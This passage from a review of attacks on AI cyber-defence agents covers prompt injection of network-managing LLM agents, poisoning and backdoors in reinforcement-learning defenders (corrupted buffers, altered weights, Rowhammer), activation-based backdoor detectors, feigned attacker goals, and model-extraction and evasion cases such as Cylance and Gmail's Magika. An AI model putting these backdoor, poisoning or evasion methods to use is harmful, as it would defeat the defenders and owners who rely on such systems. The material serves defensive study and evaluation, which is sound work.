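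Defences are more effective when the decision to act doesn't depend on the suspect text. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage networks, using three small models and 240 attacks. With no defence, 82.5% of the attacks led to an unsafe action. Better prompts reduced this to between 18% and 26%, and a second model that judged the proposed action without seeing the suspect text reduced it to 10%. Blocking every configuration change reduced it to 5% but also stopped all the legitimate changes. The last defence used ordinary code to check each proposed change against a separate record of approvals. It allowed no unsafe actions in the 240 attacks (the upper limit of the 95% interval is 1.58%) and let every approved change through.

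The gate works only while the attacker can't alter the approval record. It also suits planned maintenance better than defence, because nobody will have approved isolating a server that an intruder is about to attack. *LivePI*, by Zhao (2026), tested general-purpose agents. Combining prompt filtering with a check before every tool call stopped every attack tried on GPT-5.3-Codex without disrupting ordinary tasks, but those agents were not defending a network either.

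A defender needs rules about evidence and targets in place of an approval record. *PocketAgents* (2026), a design for a library of small defensive agents, lets ordinary code reject an agent's report if it names a target that never appeared in the telemetry the agent received. This check catches invented targets, but not a healthy server that the attacker has made look suspicious, because that server does appear in the telemetry.

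### Cross-checking sensors

Comparing independent sources is the natural answer to a false signal, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends it where one dishonest signal could steer a repair. But the choice of rule decides which attack gets harder. Suppose that there are two sensors and the attacker can falsify each with probability 0.3, independently of the other. If one alert is enough for the defender to act, the attacker can provoke it with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and hide from it with probability 0.3² = 0.09. If the defender waits for both sensors to agree, the two figures change places. With three sensors and a majority vote, both are:

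3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The third sensor makes the defender reasonably resistant to both attacks. The calculation fails if all three sensors run on one machine, because an intruder with root access to that machine can falsify them all at once.

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs intrusions from incomplete logs by cross-checking sources. A language model proposes the missing steps, and ordinary code confirms a step only if its identifiers match a record from another surviving source. If too much of the chain remains unconfirmed, the search stops and reports that the evidence is insufficient. This reduced invented chains of events from 61.5% to 6.4%. When the researchers deleted 70% of targeted logs, the system found less, but over 84% of what it reported was still correct, and 95.7% of investigations halted without inventing a chain. The method assumes that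 at least one independent source survives. Forged records are also harder to deal with than deleted ones, because a forged record can supply the match that the code requires.

There is some evidence that Canale's full system resists deliberate deception. It links the accounts, machines and services involved in an event, so one attack usually raises several alerts. The adaptive attacker tried to make Gemini 4 close seven attacks and failed each time. Twice the model closed the targeted alert, but another alert remained that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attempts are too few to rule out a substantial success rate. Linking also creates more work, with 4.3 case files opened for each attack found, compared with 2.2 without the links.

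### How much authority should the defender hold?

Since none of these measures is complete, the owner also has to decide how much damage a deceived defender could do. One way to limit the damage is to let the model decide fewer cases. In Canale's full system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. Over three simulated runs, the detection stage found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached a person whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 lost none of the remaining 25, but it lost four in three new runs, so the rules limit the damage without making the model reliable.

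The rules should not depend on the model's stated confidence. Canale let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had wrongly dismissed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day. However, a small model that Canale trained for the same job output a confidence of 90% with every answer, so the confidence test never kept it from closing an alert.

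Human approval is the usual safeguard for actions, and Canale simulated how much it slows the response. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 of 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes and with 76 reviews a day. When software acted on the model's confident verdicts and a person reviewed only the doubtful ones, the company contained 17, in a median of 8.9 minutes and with 6 reviews a day. Automation was faster, but it missed nearly half of the attacks that people would have contained, mostly because the model had dismissed them.

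Two of the software's 16 actions a day hit harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. A stricter confidence threshold only reduced this to 1.3 of 14. The ratio would probably be worse at a real company, because the simulation had about 49 attacks a day. With a tenth as many attacks and the same amount of harmless activity, the software would take roughly 1.4 correct actions a day and 2 wrong ones, even if no one tried to provoke mistakes.

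Human reviewers can also be deceived if they approve actions based on a model's summary, because the summary is the output that injected text corrupts most easily. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any judgement that activity is benign, so that a person can check them. Reviewers also have limited time, and an attacker who floods them with alerts delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

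Shah suggests letting the agent read whatever it needs, requiring a person to approve any change, and blocking commands that alter permissions or open a shell. This is sensible for a debugging agent, which can usually wait for approval, but a defender facing destructive software sometimes can't. If the software reaches another machine every two minutes, the 20 minutes that approval adds would let it reach ten more.

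Reversible actions recover much of that time. Suppose the defender may isolate a server at once, but only a person may wipe it. If the alert was false, a reviewer who arrives 20 minutes later reconnects the server, and the company has lost 20 minutes of its work. If the alert was true and waiting would have cost ten machines, each needing eight hours to rebuild, the delay would have cost 4,800 minutes. Writing p for the probability that the alert is true, isolating the server is worthwhile when:

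p × 4,800 > (1 − p) × 20

This holds for any p above about 0.4%, so a defender concerned only with average losses would isolate servers on very weak evidence. An attacker who wants to provoke isolation can then create as many weak signals as it likes, and the defender loses another 20 minutes to each one.

Limiting how often the defender can act without approval caps the damage an attacker can cause with false alerts. If the defender may isolate three servers an hour without approval, and each false isolation lasts 20 minutes, the attacker can cause at most 60 minutes of lost server time per hour, equivalent to keeping one server permanently offline. The limit also slows the response to a large attack. If an intruder takes nine servers at once, the defender isolates three immediately, three an hour later and the last three after two hours. An attacker could also use up the allowance with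 false alerts before starting the real attack.

The owner can reduce that drawback by sending alerts to a person once the allowance runs out. Going by Canale's median, the remaining servers would then wait about 29 minutes, no longer than they would without automation, unless the false alerts have also overwhelmed the reviewers. The limit must also account for what each machine does. In CAGE 2, isolating the operational server even once would stop the factory, so an allowance of three machines an hour would not prevent a shutdown if that server could be one of them.

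## Can an attacker corrupt the defender while it learns?

A false alert deceives a defender that has finished learning only for as long as the alert lasts. If the defender is still learning, the same alert can poison its policy, and the defender may keep making the mistake after its telemetry is accurate again.

### False readings in training

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the early experiments on poisoning a network defender. The experiments used an emulated network of 32 nodes, in which real control software managed virtual machines and switches. The attacker already controlled three nodes and tried to spread to a critical server.

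At each step, the defender could isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server, or do nothing. It saw which links were on and which nodes its detection system reported as compromised. That system caught 90% of compromises and gave no false alarms until the attacker interfered with it. The researchers trained one defender with DDQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and another with A3C, which learns a policy more directly. Without poisoning, both protected the server, and the DDQN defender preserved 21 nodes while the A3C defender preserved 20.

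The researchers first let the attacker flip the sign of up to 5% of the rewards. This delayed learning, sometimes by a lot, but the DDQN defender still found the best actions. The flips were probably too rare to change which action looked best. If an action earns 1 and the attacker flips one reward in 20, its average reward is still 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which beats an action that earns 0.5.

False readings did far more damage. In each step the attacker could make one clean node look compromised and one compromised node look clean. It chose the two nodes that made the defender's best next action look least attractive. A simplified version of what DDQN learns shows why this works:

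value of an action = reward now + 0.9 × value of the best action in the next state

Suppose that isolating a node earns a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state whose best action is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the defender should learn a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. If false readings make the best action in the next state look worth only 0.5, it learns 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 instead. It will then prefer any alternative it values at more than 0.95, even though isolating the node was right.

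An attacker with full access to the model and a free choice of nodes cut the average number of preserved nodes from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C. Few real attackers could falsify reports from so many nodes, so Han and colleagues also tested an attacker limited to two nodes for each kind of false reading. This attack was weaker, but on average fewer than half of the nodes still survived. Poisoning also worked when the attacker interfered with only the first three steps of each training game. An attacker without access to the model did almost as well by training a substitute model and choosing false readings that worked against the substitute.

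In their 2019 experiments, Han and colleagues used an emulated network of 100 nodes and let the attacker see only a third or a half of it. The attacker had to train its substitute on that part. The attack still worked against both kinds of defender, so keeping the model secret is weak protection. The attack generally did more damage when the attacker saw more of the network, and in its strongest form it made the defender lose the critical server in almost every run.

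Neither paper describes a separate test of the poisoned defender with accurate readings, so some of the damage may come from the false readings themselves rather than from what the defender learned from them.

### Two attempts to undo the poisoning

The 2018 paper also describes a form of adversarial training, in which the learner trains on examples altered to prepare it for an attack. The defender raised each positive reward by 5%, unless it had chosen the action at random. The researchers reasoned that when poisoning starts, the defender's preferred action is probably still the right one, so a small bonus helps it keep that preference. This made training much less vulnerable in the one setting they tried, a result they called preliminary. The method did not work well on the larger network.

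For that network, Han and colleagues designed an "inversion" defence, which runs the attacker's search backwards. For each piece of experience, the defender checks every node and finds the readings that, if reversed, would make its preferred action look most attractive. It then reverses those readings and trains on the result. The defender must guess how many readings the attacker falsifies in each step. The attacker falsified two of each kind, and the defence helped whether the defender guessed one, two or three. The defender lost the critical server in less than 30% of runs on average, down from almost 100%.

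The defence slows training considerably because it checks every node. When there was no attack, the defence did little harm. The defender usually still learned the best actions, and where the DDQN version did not, it preserved one fewer node.

The method's weakness is that it relies more on the defender's current preferences than on its sensors. An accurate report that should change those preferences could look false, and the defender would then reverse it. An attacker that knew about the defence could try to cause this, but the experiments did not include such an attacker. The researchers pointed out in their 2018 paper that many defences for other learned systems fail once the attacker knows how they work, so the 30% figure may be optimistic.

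### Backdoors

A defender that keeps losing its critical server will probably fail its owner's tests. A backdoor is harder to find because the defender behaves normally until a trigger the attacker chose appears. For example, a network defender could do well in every test game and still ignore an intruder who causes one particular pattern of alerts.

*Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Cardiff University, gives the most detailed account of where an attacker could plant a backdoor. Vyas tested three attacks on agents that play Atari video games. The trigger was a small patch on the screen, and none of the tests involved a computer network.

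One attack plants a backdoor by corrupting the rollout buffer, a training component that stores recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. Developers often download such components and seldom read their code. The corrupted buffer poisoned only 0.03% of training steps, about 6,000 of 20 million. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as completely robust against defences that retrain the model, since the new model learns the same backdoor. That is true only if the developer retrains with the corrupted buffer. Retraining from scratch with a clean copy should remove the backdoor. It is realistic to assume that attackers can tamper with components, because they have already got a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

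Another attack changes the weights of a trained model, which requires no training data and only minutes of computing. It takes over one neuron in each layer, and together these neurons carry a signal from the trigger to the action the attacker wants. An attacker could download a public model, alter it and upload it under a similar name. But the alteration was less effective in some games, so Vyas also disabled the altered weights whenever the trigger was absent. This seems to require running code alongside the model, which is more access than a tampered file would give.

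The last attack changes the model in memory while it is running. Reading one row of a memory chip over and over can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault known as Rowhammer. The attacker uses Rowhammer to make the computer fetch the wrong block of the model's weights. Vyas simulated these faults rather than producing them on real chips.

The table shows how much of its normal score each agent kept when there was no trigger, and how much of that it lost when the trigger appeared:

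| Game | Component: kept | Component: lost | Weights: kept | Weights: lost | Memory: kept | Memory: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 93% |
| Breakout | 98% | 41% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Q*bert | 90% | 71% | 100% | 46% | 79% | 77% |
| Space Invaders | 98% | 78% | 84% | 59% | 82% | 91% |

A good backdoor leaves the agent's behavior normal when the trigger is absent, but these agents don't always behave normally. With the memory attack, the Q*bert agent lost a fifth of its score even without the trigger. A careful owner might notice the drop, but this attack happens after the model is deployed, when the owner may have stopped testing.

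The corrupted buffer lowered the Space Invaders agent's score, but the agent took the attacker's chosen action only 23% of the time when it saw the trigger. Vyas argues that the lost score matters more, because a single wrong action can be disastrous and an agent that rarely repeats it is harder to catch. This is reasonable if the attacker wants general damage, but a backdoor that works 23% of the time would be little use to an intruder who needs the defender to ignore one particular server.

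Two published methods for removing backdoors failed against the weight and memory attacks. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a treated agent with an older kind of backdoor scored about 20, while a treated agent under the memory attack scored about −20. Both methods search for the effects of poisoned training, but the memory attack does not alter training.

Vyas suggests that a trigger for a CAGE defender could be a rare combination of values in its observations. Another group had already tried a simple backdoor in CAGE 2 but did not test it against the leading defences, and Vyas considers it unrealistic. A trigger is harder to produce on a network than in a video game, where the researcher draws it on the screen. If an intruder has to cause five alerts, and each independently appears as intended 90% of the time, the full pattern appears in only 59% of attempts (0.9^5).

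### Watching the defender's activations

Vyas also proposes a detector that monitors the agent's activations, the values its neurons produce as it processes an observation. The detector learns a normal range for each of 64 neurons from 10,000 games without a trigger. In the best version, this range runs from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the neuron's activations. The detector raises an alarm when too many neurons leave their ranges during a game.

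Vyas tested the detector in MiniGrid, a simple grid world in which an agent walks to a goal. The trigger looked like an ordinary part of the world, which had been enough to defeat an earlier defence. The detector caught 92% of the games that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Vyas did not test it against the three Atari attacks.

Those figures probably overstate how well it would do elsewhere, because they come from the best of nine versions, each tested at up to 80 alarm thresholds. The thesis also recommends using the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger, but an owner who has never seen the trigger can't identify them.

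Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem if triggers are rare. Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a trigger. For every 1,000 games, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms and on average 0.92 correct ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. The detector could still help decide when to hand over to a person, provided the defender does not shut down at every alarm.

### Feigned goals

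An attacker can mislead a learning defender by attacking as though it had different goals, without falsifying anything. Researchers study this in Stackelberg games, where one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. A defender that learns from past attacks and then freezes its policy is the player that commits.

Gan and colleagues showed in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) that an attacker can manipulate such a defender by responding untruthfully while it learns. Nguyen and Xu studied a simple form of this deception in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019), where the attacker pretends to have different values and behaves accordingly. Both papers deal with abstract games, not computer networks.

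Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, worth 10 and 4 to the attacker. The game is zero-sum, and an attack on a guarded target wins nothing. If the guard covers the first target with probability c, and otherwise covers the second, the attacker can expect:

- first target: 10 × (1 − c)
- second target: 4 × c

The defender does best by making these equal, which gives c = 10/14, or 71%. The attacker then wins 2.9 on average from either target.

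Now suppose the defender doesn't know what the targets are worth. It tries different levels of coverage and watches where the attacker goes. An honest attacker would choose the first target until the guard covered it more than 71% of the time. A deceptive attacker moves to the second target once coverage of the first passes 29%, as if the values were 4 and 10. The defender believes this and settles on:

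4 × (1 − c) = 10 × c, so c = 4/14, or 29%

The defender expects to lose 2.9 per attack. The attacker then attacks the first target and wins 10 × 0.71 = 7.1 on average. This choice doesn't expose the lie, because at 29% coverage an attacker with the feigned values would find both targets equally attractive.

An attacker that feigns while the defender is learning gives up points at first. At 50% coverage, the honest choice wins 5 points and the deceptive one wins 2, so the attacker gives up 3 points per attack. Once the defender has committed to a policy, the attacker gains about 4.3 points per attack. If the learning period lasts 20 attacks at that coverage, the attacker gives up 60 points and recovers them after 14 attacks on the committed defender. Deception is therefore more worthwhile the longer the policy stays frozen.

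A good objection to this example is that a company usually knows what losing a server would cost it, so in a zero-sum game it also knows what the attacker stands to gain. It could then cover the first target 71% of the time and lose no more than 2.9 on average, whatever the attacker did. The company has a reason to learn the attacker's goals only if the attacker's gains may differ from its own losses.

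Suppose the company would lose 10 or 4, but the attacker really does value the targets at 4 and 10. Covering the first target slightly more than 29% of the time then sends the attacker to the second, and the company loses only 4 × 0.29, or about 1.1. If the attacker was pretending, the same coverage loses 7.1. With p as the probability that the attacker's behaviour is genuine, trusting it is better when:

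1.1 × p + 7.1 × (1 − p) < 2.9

This requires p to be above roughly 0.7. Gan and colleagues found that when a defender knows its own losses, manipulation normally drives it back to the cautious strategy, which it could have worked out without learning. They propose that the defender decide in advance how it will respond to each set of values it might learn, to limit what an attacker gains by faking any of them.

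### Learning in service

A defender that stops learning before it goes into service is safe from poisoning through live data, although someone could still tamper with its weights. But it keeps every fault it had, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. A defender that continues to learn can correct its faults, but an intruder's activity on the network then becomes training data, so the intruder can poison the defender without access to the developer's computers. Han and colleagues studied poisoning because they expected a network defender to keep updating its model.

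Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested a detector that retrains after each attack. They used CICIDS-2017, a research dataset of network traffic, so this was neither a live network nor a product. Four learned attackers took turns altering malicious packets to look harmless, and each earned extra reward for making changes unlike those of the others. After each attack, a learned agent chose how to retrain the detector. The table gives the detector's average accuracy:

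| Attacker | Before the attack | Just after the attack | On mixed traffic after the attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 84.2% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 34.8% | 60.4% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 7.4% | 56.4% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 4.3% | 44.7% | 92.4% |

Retraining restored most of the accuracy each time, which is a strong argument against freezing a detector. But the next attacker broke the retrained version, and the later attacks did more damage than the first. The fall to 4.3% overstates the effect in normal use, since accuracy after that attack was 44.7% on a mixture of harmless, malicious and altered traffic.

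Rivas and Piplai attribute the repeated failures to the variety of the attacks, but another of their experiments casts some doubt on this. When a single attacker continued for three rounds, the detector's accuracy fell to 88.8%, 31.5% and then 4.8%, almost the same sequence as with three different attackers. The attacker's practice may therefore matter more than variety, or repeated retraining may have made the detector more fragile. The attackers changed the numbers that describe a packet, not the packet itself, and some of those changes might be impossible to make on a real network.

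These attackers evaded the detector without trying to corrupt its training, but one of the four retraining methods could turn evasion into poisoning. In pseudo-labelling, the detector labels new traffic itself and then trains on those labels. If an attack left it recognising only 7% of altered malicious packets, it would label the other 93% as harmless, and training on those labels would reinforce the mistake. Using only the labels the detector is confident about would help, except where it is confidently wrong. Human analysts can supply better labels, but only for a small share of the traffic, and attackers who use several methods at once divide the analysts' attention.

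As a compromise, the owner can collect the defender's experience in service, train a separate copy on it, and replace the working defender only if the copy passes a set of tests. The tests would probably catch poisoning as severe as in the 2018 experiments, where the number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to about 3. They would miss a backdoor unless they happened to include its trigger. They could also miss the effect of an attacker feigning its goals if the owner based the test attacks on the same misleading behaviour.

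Slow poisoning could get past the tests too. Han and colleagues, in a review of earlier work, mention a "boiling frog" attack on a detector of unusual traffic, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so gradually that no single update looks wrong. If an owner accepts any update that scores at least 98% as well as the previous version, 20 updates could reduce the score to 0.98^20, or 67%, of its original value. Comparing every update with the original version would prevent this. But the original tests will match the network less and less well as it changes, so the owner will need new ones based on data that an attacker could not have influenced.

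## What does an attacker gain by copying the defender?

An attacker who can't tamper with a defender's training may still be able to get a copy of the finished model. The attacker can then practise against the copy in private and use it as the frozen opponent that systems such as Trident need for training.

### Theft and imitation

An attacker can copy the model file from a machine it protects, either by buying the product or by breaking into a customer's computer. This copy is exact, and the attacker can examine its internals.

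The other way is to train an imitation. The attacker sends inputs to the original, records its answers, and trains a new model to give the same ones. According to *Zen and the Art of Adversarial ML* (Pearce, 2021), this requires only a starting set of examples and the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs. The imitation is approximate, and probably least accurate on inputs unlike those the attacker tried.

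The number of inputs an attacker needs to copy a detector depends on how much each answer reveals. Suppose a detector adds up 100 weighted features and a constant, and blocks a file if the total is above zero. If it shows the total, an attacker who can set the features freely needs 101 files, because 101 equations are enough to solve for 101 unknowns. If it shows only "blocked" or "allowed", the attacker must find points where the verdict changes. Halving the range seven times locates one such point to within 1%, and 100 points fix the boundary, so the attacker needs about 700 answers. Real detectors are more complicated, and copying them takes many more answers.

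A response agent on a live network would be harder to copy, because the attacker has to carry out an intrusion for each input and gets only the agent's next action as output.

### Why attacks transfer

An attack prepared on an exact copy works on the original until the vendor changes the model, unless some other safeguard stops it. An attack prepared on an imitation can also work, because models trained for the same task on similar data rely on many of the same features.

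The simple detector above shows how this happens. Suppose the attacker alters a file in whatever direction lowers the copy's score fastest. Then:

fall in original's score = size of change × length of original's weight vector × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two models' weights. Its cosine is 1 if the weights point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. When the cosine is 0.5, the attacker has to make a change twice as large as it would with access to the original model.

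Using several copies helps the attacker. Suppose each model's weights combine a part that every model learns with an equally large part that depends on accidents of its training. The cosine between any two models is then 0.5. If the attacker averages many copies, their accidental parts cancel out, and the cosine between the average and the original rises towards 0.71. At that limit, the attacker needs a change only 1.4 times as large as it would with the original.

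An attack developed on a copy fails to transfer to the original when the original processes its input differently, when the vendor has updated the original, or when the attack exploits a quirk of the copy.

### Cylance, 2019

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how researchers at Skylight Cyber studied a model that came with the product. Cylance had encrypted the model file, but the researchers could use the product's own code to load it and score any program they chose.

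The model measured 7,000 features of each program and gave it a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). Many of the features would be hard to alter, but some depended only on the text inside the file. The researchers found that the model strongly favoured text from one harmless program. Adding that text to a well-known hacking tool raised its score from −852 to 999.

Skylight Cyber reports that the method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, reports in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the method had a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests. Even the lower rate is serious, because an attacker with the model can check each file privately and send only those that pass.

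BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, confirmed the flaw but denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Skylight Cyber had run modified programs on test machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product had blocked them.

Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July, the day Skylight Cyber published it, and had a fix by 21 July. It corrected the scoring in its cloud service first, and SecurityWeek reported that new software would reach customers' machines over the next few days. The product updated itself when it connected to Cylance's servers, so customers did not have to install anything. BlackBerry said the company added checks for tampering, strengthened the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry's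 *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) adds that the testing firm SE Labs examined the latest version at the company's request.

Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the flaw. But on 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and it published the text it had withheld. Skylight could not check the enterprise edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use the remaining features for similar tricks, though it based this on neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition.

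### Proofpoint, 2019

Proofpoint's email filter wrote its model's scores into message headers, the technical lines at the top of an email. If a customer's mail server returned a message sent to a non-existent address, the scores could go back to the sender. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes collecting scored messages and training a "copy-cat" model on them, without access to the original model. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the danger is that an attacker could write emails that get better scores from the filter.

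Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that all versions of the filter were affected but rates the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an interim result in a spam engine that did not use it directly to block spam and played no part in detecting malware. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient, so a copy of the older engine would not predict the newer one's behavior.

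These are the vendor's claims, and Pearce and Landers do not report how many emails written with the copy's help reached an inbox. Their work shows that an outsider could imitate a commercial filter from its scores, but not how useful the imitation was.

Customers had to fix the problem themselves by changing their settings. Proofpoint advised them to reject mail for non-existent recipients before it reached the servers that returned it. They could also stop adding the scores to messages. Unlike Cylance's customers, those who missed the advice would have stayed exposed.

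### Gmail, 2025

In a more recent case, Google had published the model, so an attacker didn't have to steal or imitate it. The model, Magika, is a neural network that identifies a file's type, which helps Gmail send the file to the right malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that Gmail was running the same weights as the public release.

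Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever the file's size. The researchers made it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing 13 bytes, and the files stayed valid. With Gmail's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through the live service to their own account, and it arrived.

That test used a single PDF, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed against Gmail as a whole. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed and removed its file extension so that Gmail's other rules would not send it to the PDF scanner. The copy therefore helped them evade only one component, and they had to bypass the rest without it. Google has since replaced the production model with one that differs from the public release. The new model runs on Google's servers, so users did not have to update anything.

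### On the protected machine or in a data centre?

Lohn and colleagues describe a trade-off in where a defensive agent runs: an agent on the machine it protects is easy to steal, but one in a remote data centre depends on a link that an attacker may disrupt. The Cylance case supports the claim that an agent on the protected machine is easy to steal.

An agent on the protected machine also has to be small, so that it leaves the machine enough computing power for its own work. Lohn and colleagues note that smaller agents are faster and cheaper to run but usually less capable. The winning CAGE 2 entry would fit on almost any machine, while the agent that learned to play the video game Dota 2 had 159 million parameters, which would take up 636 megabytes at four bytes each. Lohn and colleagues expect that even modest growth from today's agents could require separate computers with graphics processors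 just to run the defence, and that further growth could require clusters of them.

Running the agent in a data centre removes the limit on the model's size and makes the model harder to steal, but any delay on the link gives the attacker time. In CAGE 2, one step can be enough for an intruder to get root. If the link fails completely, the remote agent can do nothing.

If the owner keeps a small agent on each machine as a backup, an attacker could copy it, prepare an attack that beats it, and then cut the machine's network connection so that only the backup is left to defend it. Isolating any machine that loses contact would stop this, but it would also isolate healthy machines during ordinary network faults.

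Moving the model to a data centre protects it better against theft than against imitation. Researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's model from its scores, without ever having the model itself.

### One weakness, thousands of customers

When customers run identical models, an attack that beats one customer's model beats them all, so an attack that would lose money on any single target can still be worth preparing. Suppose a bypass costs $50,000 to find and earns $1,000 on average from each organisation attacked. The attacker would break even at 50 organisations. BlackBerry claimed in a 2019 brochure that more than 3,400 organisations and 14.5 million devices used its Cylance products. At 3,400 organisations, the bypass would earn $3.4 million.

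Giving customers different models is an old proposal. Klein and Peters (2015), in *Defeating Machine Learning*, called it "defense through diversity". Nasr and colleagues measured how well several kinds of variation protect a private version of Magika from attacks prepared on other models:

| How the private model differs | Success of attacks prepared on copies | Cost to the defender |
|---|---|---|
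| No difference | 90% with 5 bytes changed | None |
| Trained again from a different random start | 35% with 10 bytes changed, using one copy | Another training run |
| Reads different parts of the file | Above 90%, using up to 4,096 copies | Another training run |
| Scrambles the input with a secret key | 20% with 50 bytes changed, using 512 copies | Another training run, under a microsecond per file and some accuracy |

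(The first row needs fewer than 13 bytes because that test did not require the altered files to keep working.)

Retraining helps against an attacker with one copy. If a vendor split its 3,400 customers equally among ten different models, and an attack on one model had a 35% chance of working on each of the others, the attack would reach 340 + 0.35 × 3,060 = 1,411 organisations on average, instead of all 3,400. But the vendor would have to test and maintain ten models, and the attacker could recover much of the loss by training more copies. In the researchers' experiments, using more copies brought the attack's success close to that of attacking the original directly. Training copies takes data as well as computing power, and the researchers collected 20 million files for theirs.

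Using a secret key worked much better. The defender scrambles each 16-byte block of the input with the key before it reaches the model, so the attacker can't predict how a change will affect the model's input. Google deployed this version in Gmail with only one round of the cipher, because stronger scrambling reduced accuracy too much.

An attacker could exceed the 20% figure. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a malware author can change far more than 50 bytes, and that an attacker with the key could still succeed. Google can guard the key because it keeps the model on its own servers. A product that ran on customers' machines would have to include the key, and Skylight Cyber got past Cylance's encryption in that situation.

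Proofpoint's newer engine takes variation much further by adjusting to each recipient. An attacker who copied the scoring for one recipient would learn less about the scoring for another. But the vendor can't test every version before deploying it, and a model that adjusts to incoming mail may be easier to poison.

Vendors can also make imitation harder by revealing less. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, recommends showing fewer results, giving less precise numbers and limiting the number of queries, but it does not report how well these measures work. In the 100-feature example, hiding the score raises the number of answers the attacker needs from 101 to about 700, which slows the attacker more than it stops them. Hiding the score also takes information away from administrators. Proofpoint says its customers mostly used the score headers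 to see how the filter had judged a message.

A limit on queries slows an attacker's copying if the vendor can tell who is asking. At 20 answers a day, collecting 700 answers takes 35 days from one account but only a day from 35 accounts. An email filter is especially hard to protect this way because it has to judge every message that arrives, and a strict limit would hold up legitimate senders. The limit doesn't help once an attacker has the model file, because the attacker can then score any number of inputs on a computer the vendor can't see.

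## Why is a fielded defender hard to upgrade?

When an attack works on a defender, its owner wants to change the defender so that it stops the attack. Cylance had an incomplete fix for its detector within three days. An agent that learned its responses by reinforcement learning would probably take longer to change. Rice and colleagues know of no such agent in production, so the evidence on each step of an upgrade comes from simulators, test networks and other security products.

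Suppose a company runs a defender like the ones in CAGE 2, and its analysts report that after the defender restores a server, the same intruder soon takes it back. The developer has to reproduce the fault, model it in a simulator, retrain the policy, test the result, get it approved and distribute it. Someone then has to monitor the new version in service and go back to the old one if it does harm.

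### Reproducing the fault

To reproduce the fault, the developer needs the exact policy file, the telemetry it received and a record of what it did. Lohn and colleagues list such records among the requirements for fielding an agent. Even then, a replay may go differently, because telemetry doesn't show the network's true state and many policies pick actions at random. If the fault appears in one in ten replays, a developer who runs 20 replays has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of never seeing it, and may wrongly close the report.

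The software around the policy can also make a defender harder to upgrade. KEEP and H-MARL, the two CAGE 4 defenders with released policies, each needed a particular version of a library that their developers had not listed, and their software requirements conflicted. KEEP's unseeded random choices also changed the result of a two-game test. Rice and colleagues got −154 before they fixed the seed and −194 afterwards, when two different machines gave exactly the same result. A vendor can avoid most of these problems by storing the complete software environment with every version it ships.

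### Modelling the intruder

The developer then needs a simulated attacker that does what the real one did. Meander is unsuitable because it generally doesn't exploit the same host twice, even if it has since lost that host. Wolk and colleagues removed this restriction to make a variant called RandomMeander. The variant is less efficient because it wastes turns on hosts it already holds. Over 100 steps, an undefended network loses 794 points to it, compared with 972 to Meander.

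Most of the trained defenders still did worse against this attacker. Wolk and colleagues' ensemble lost 26.8 points instead of 19.5, and a single policy they had tuned lost 37.5 instead of 22.8. They think this is partly because the defenders had never encountered an attacker that retakes lost hosts. The company's complaint is therefore plausible, and in this form it is easy to model.

The failure the analysts saw may have another cause, though. The intruder might have stolen a password and used it to log back in after each Restore. CAGE 2 does not simulate stolen passwords that survive a Restore, so in that case a developer who trained against RandomMeander would be fixing a different fault.

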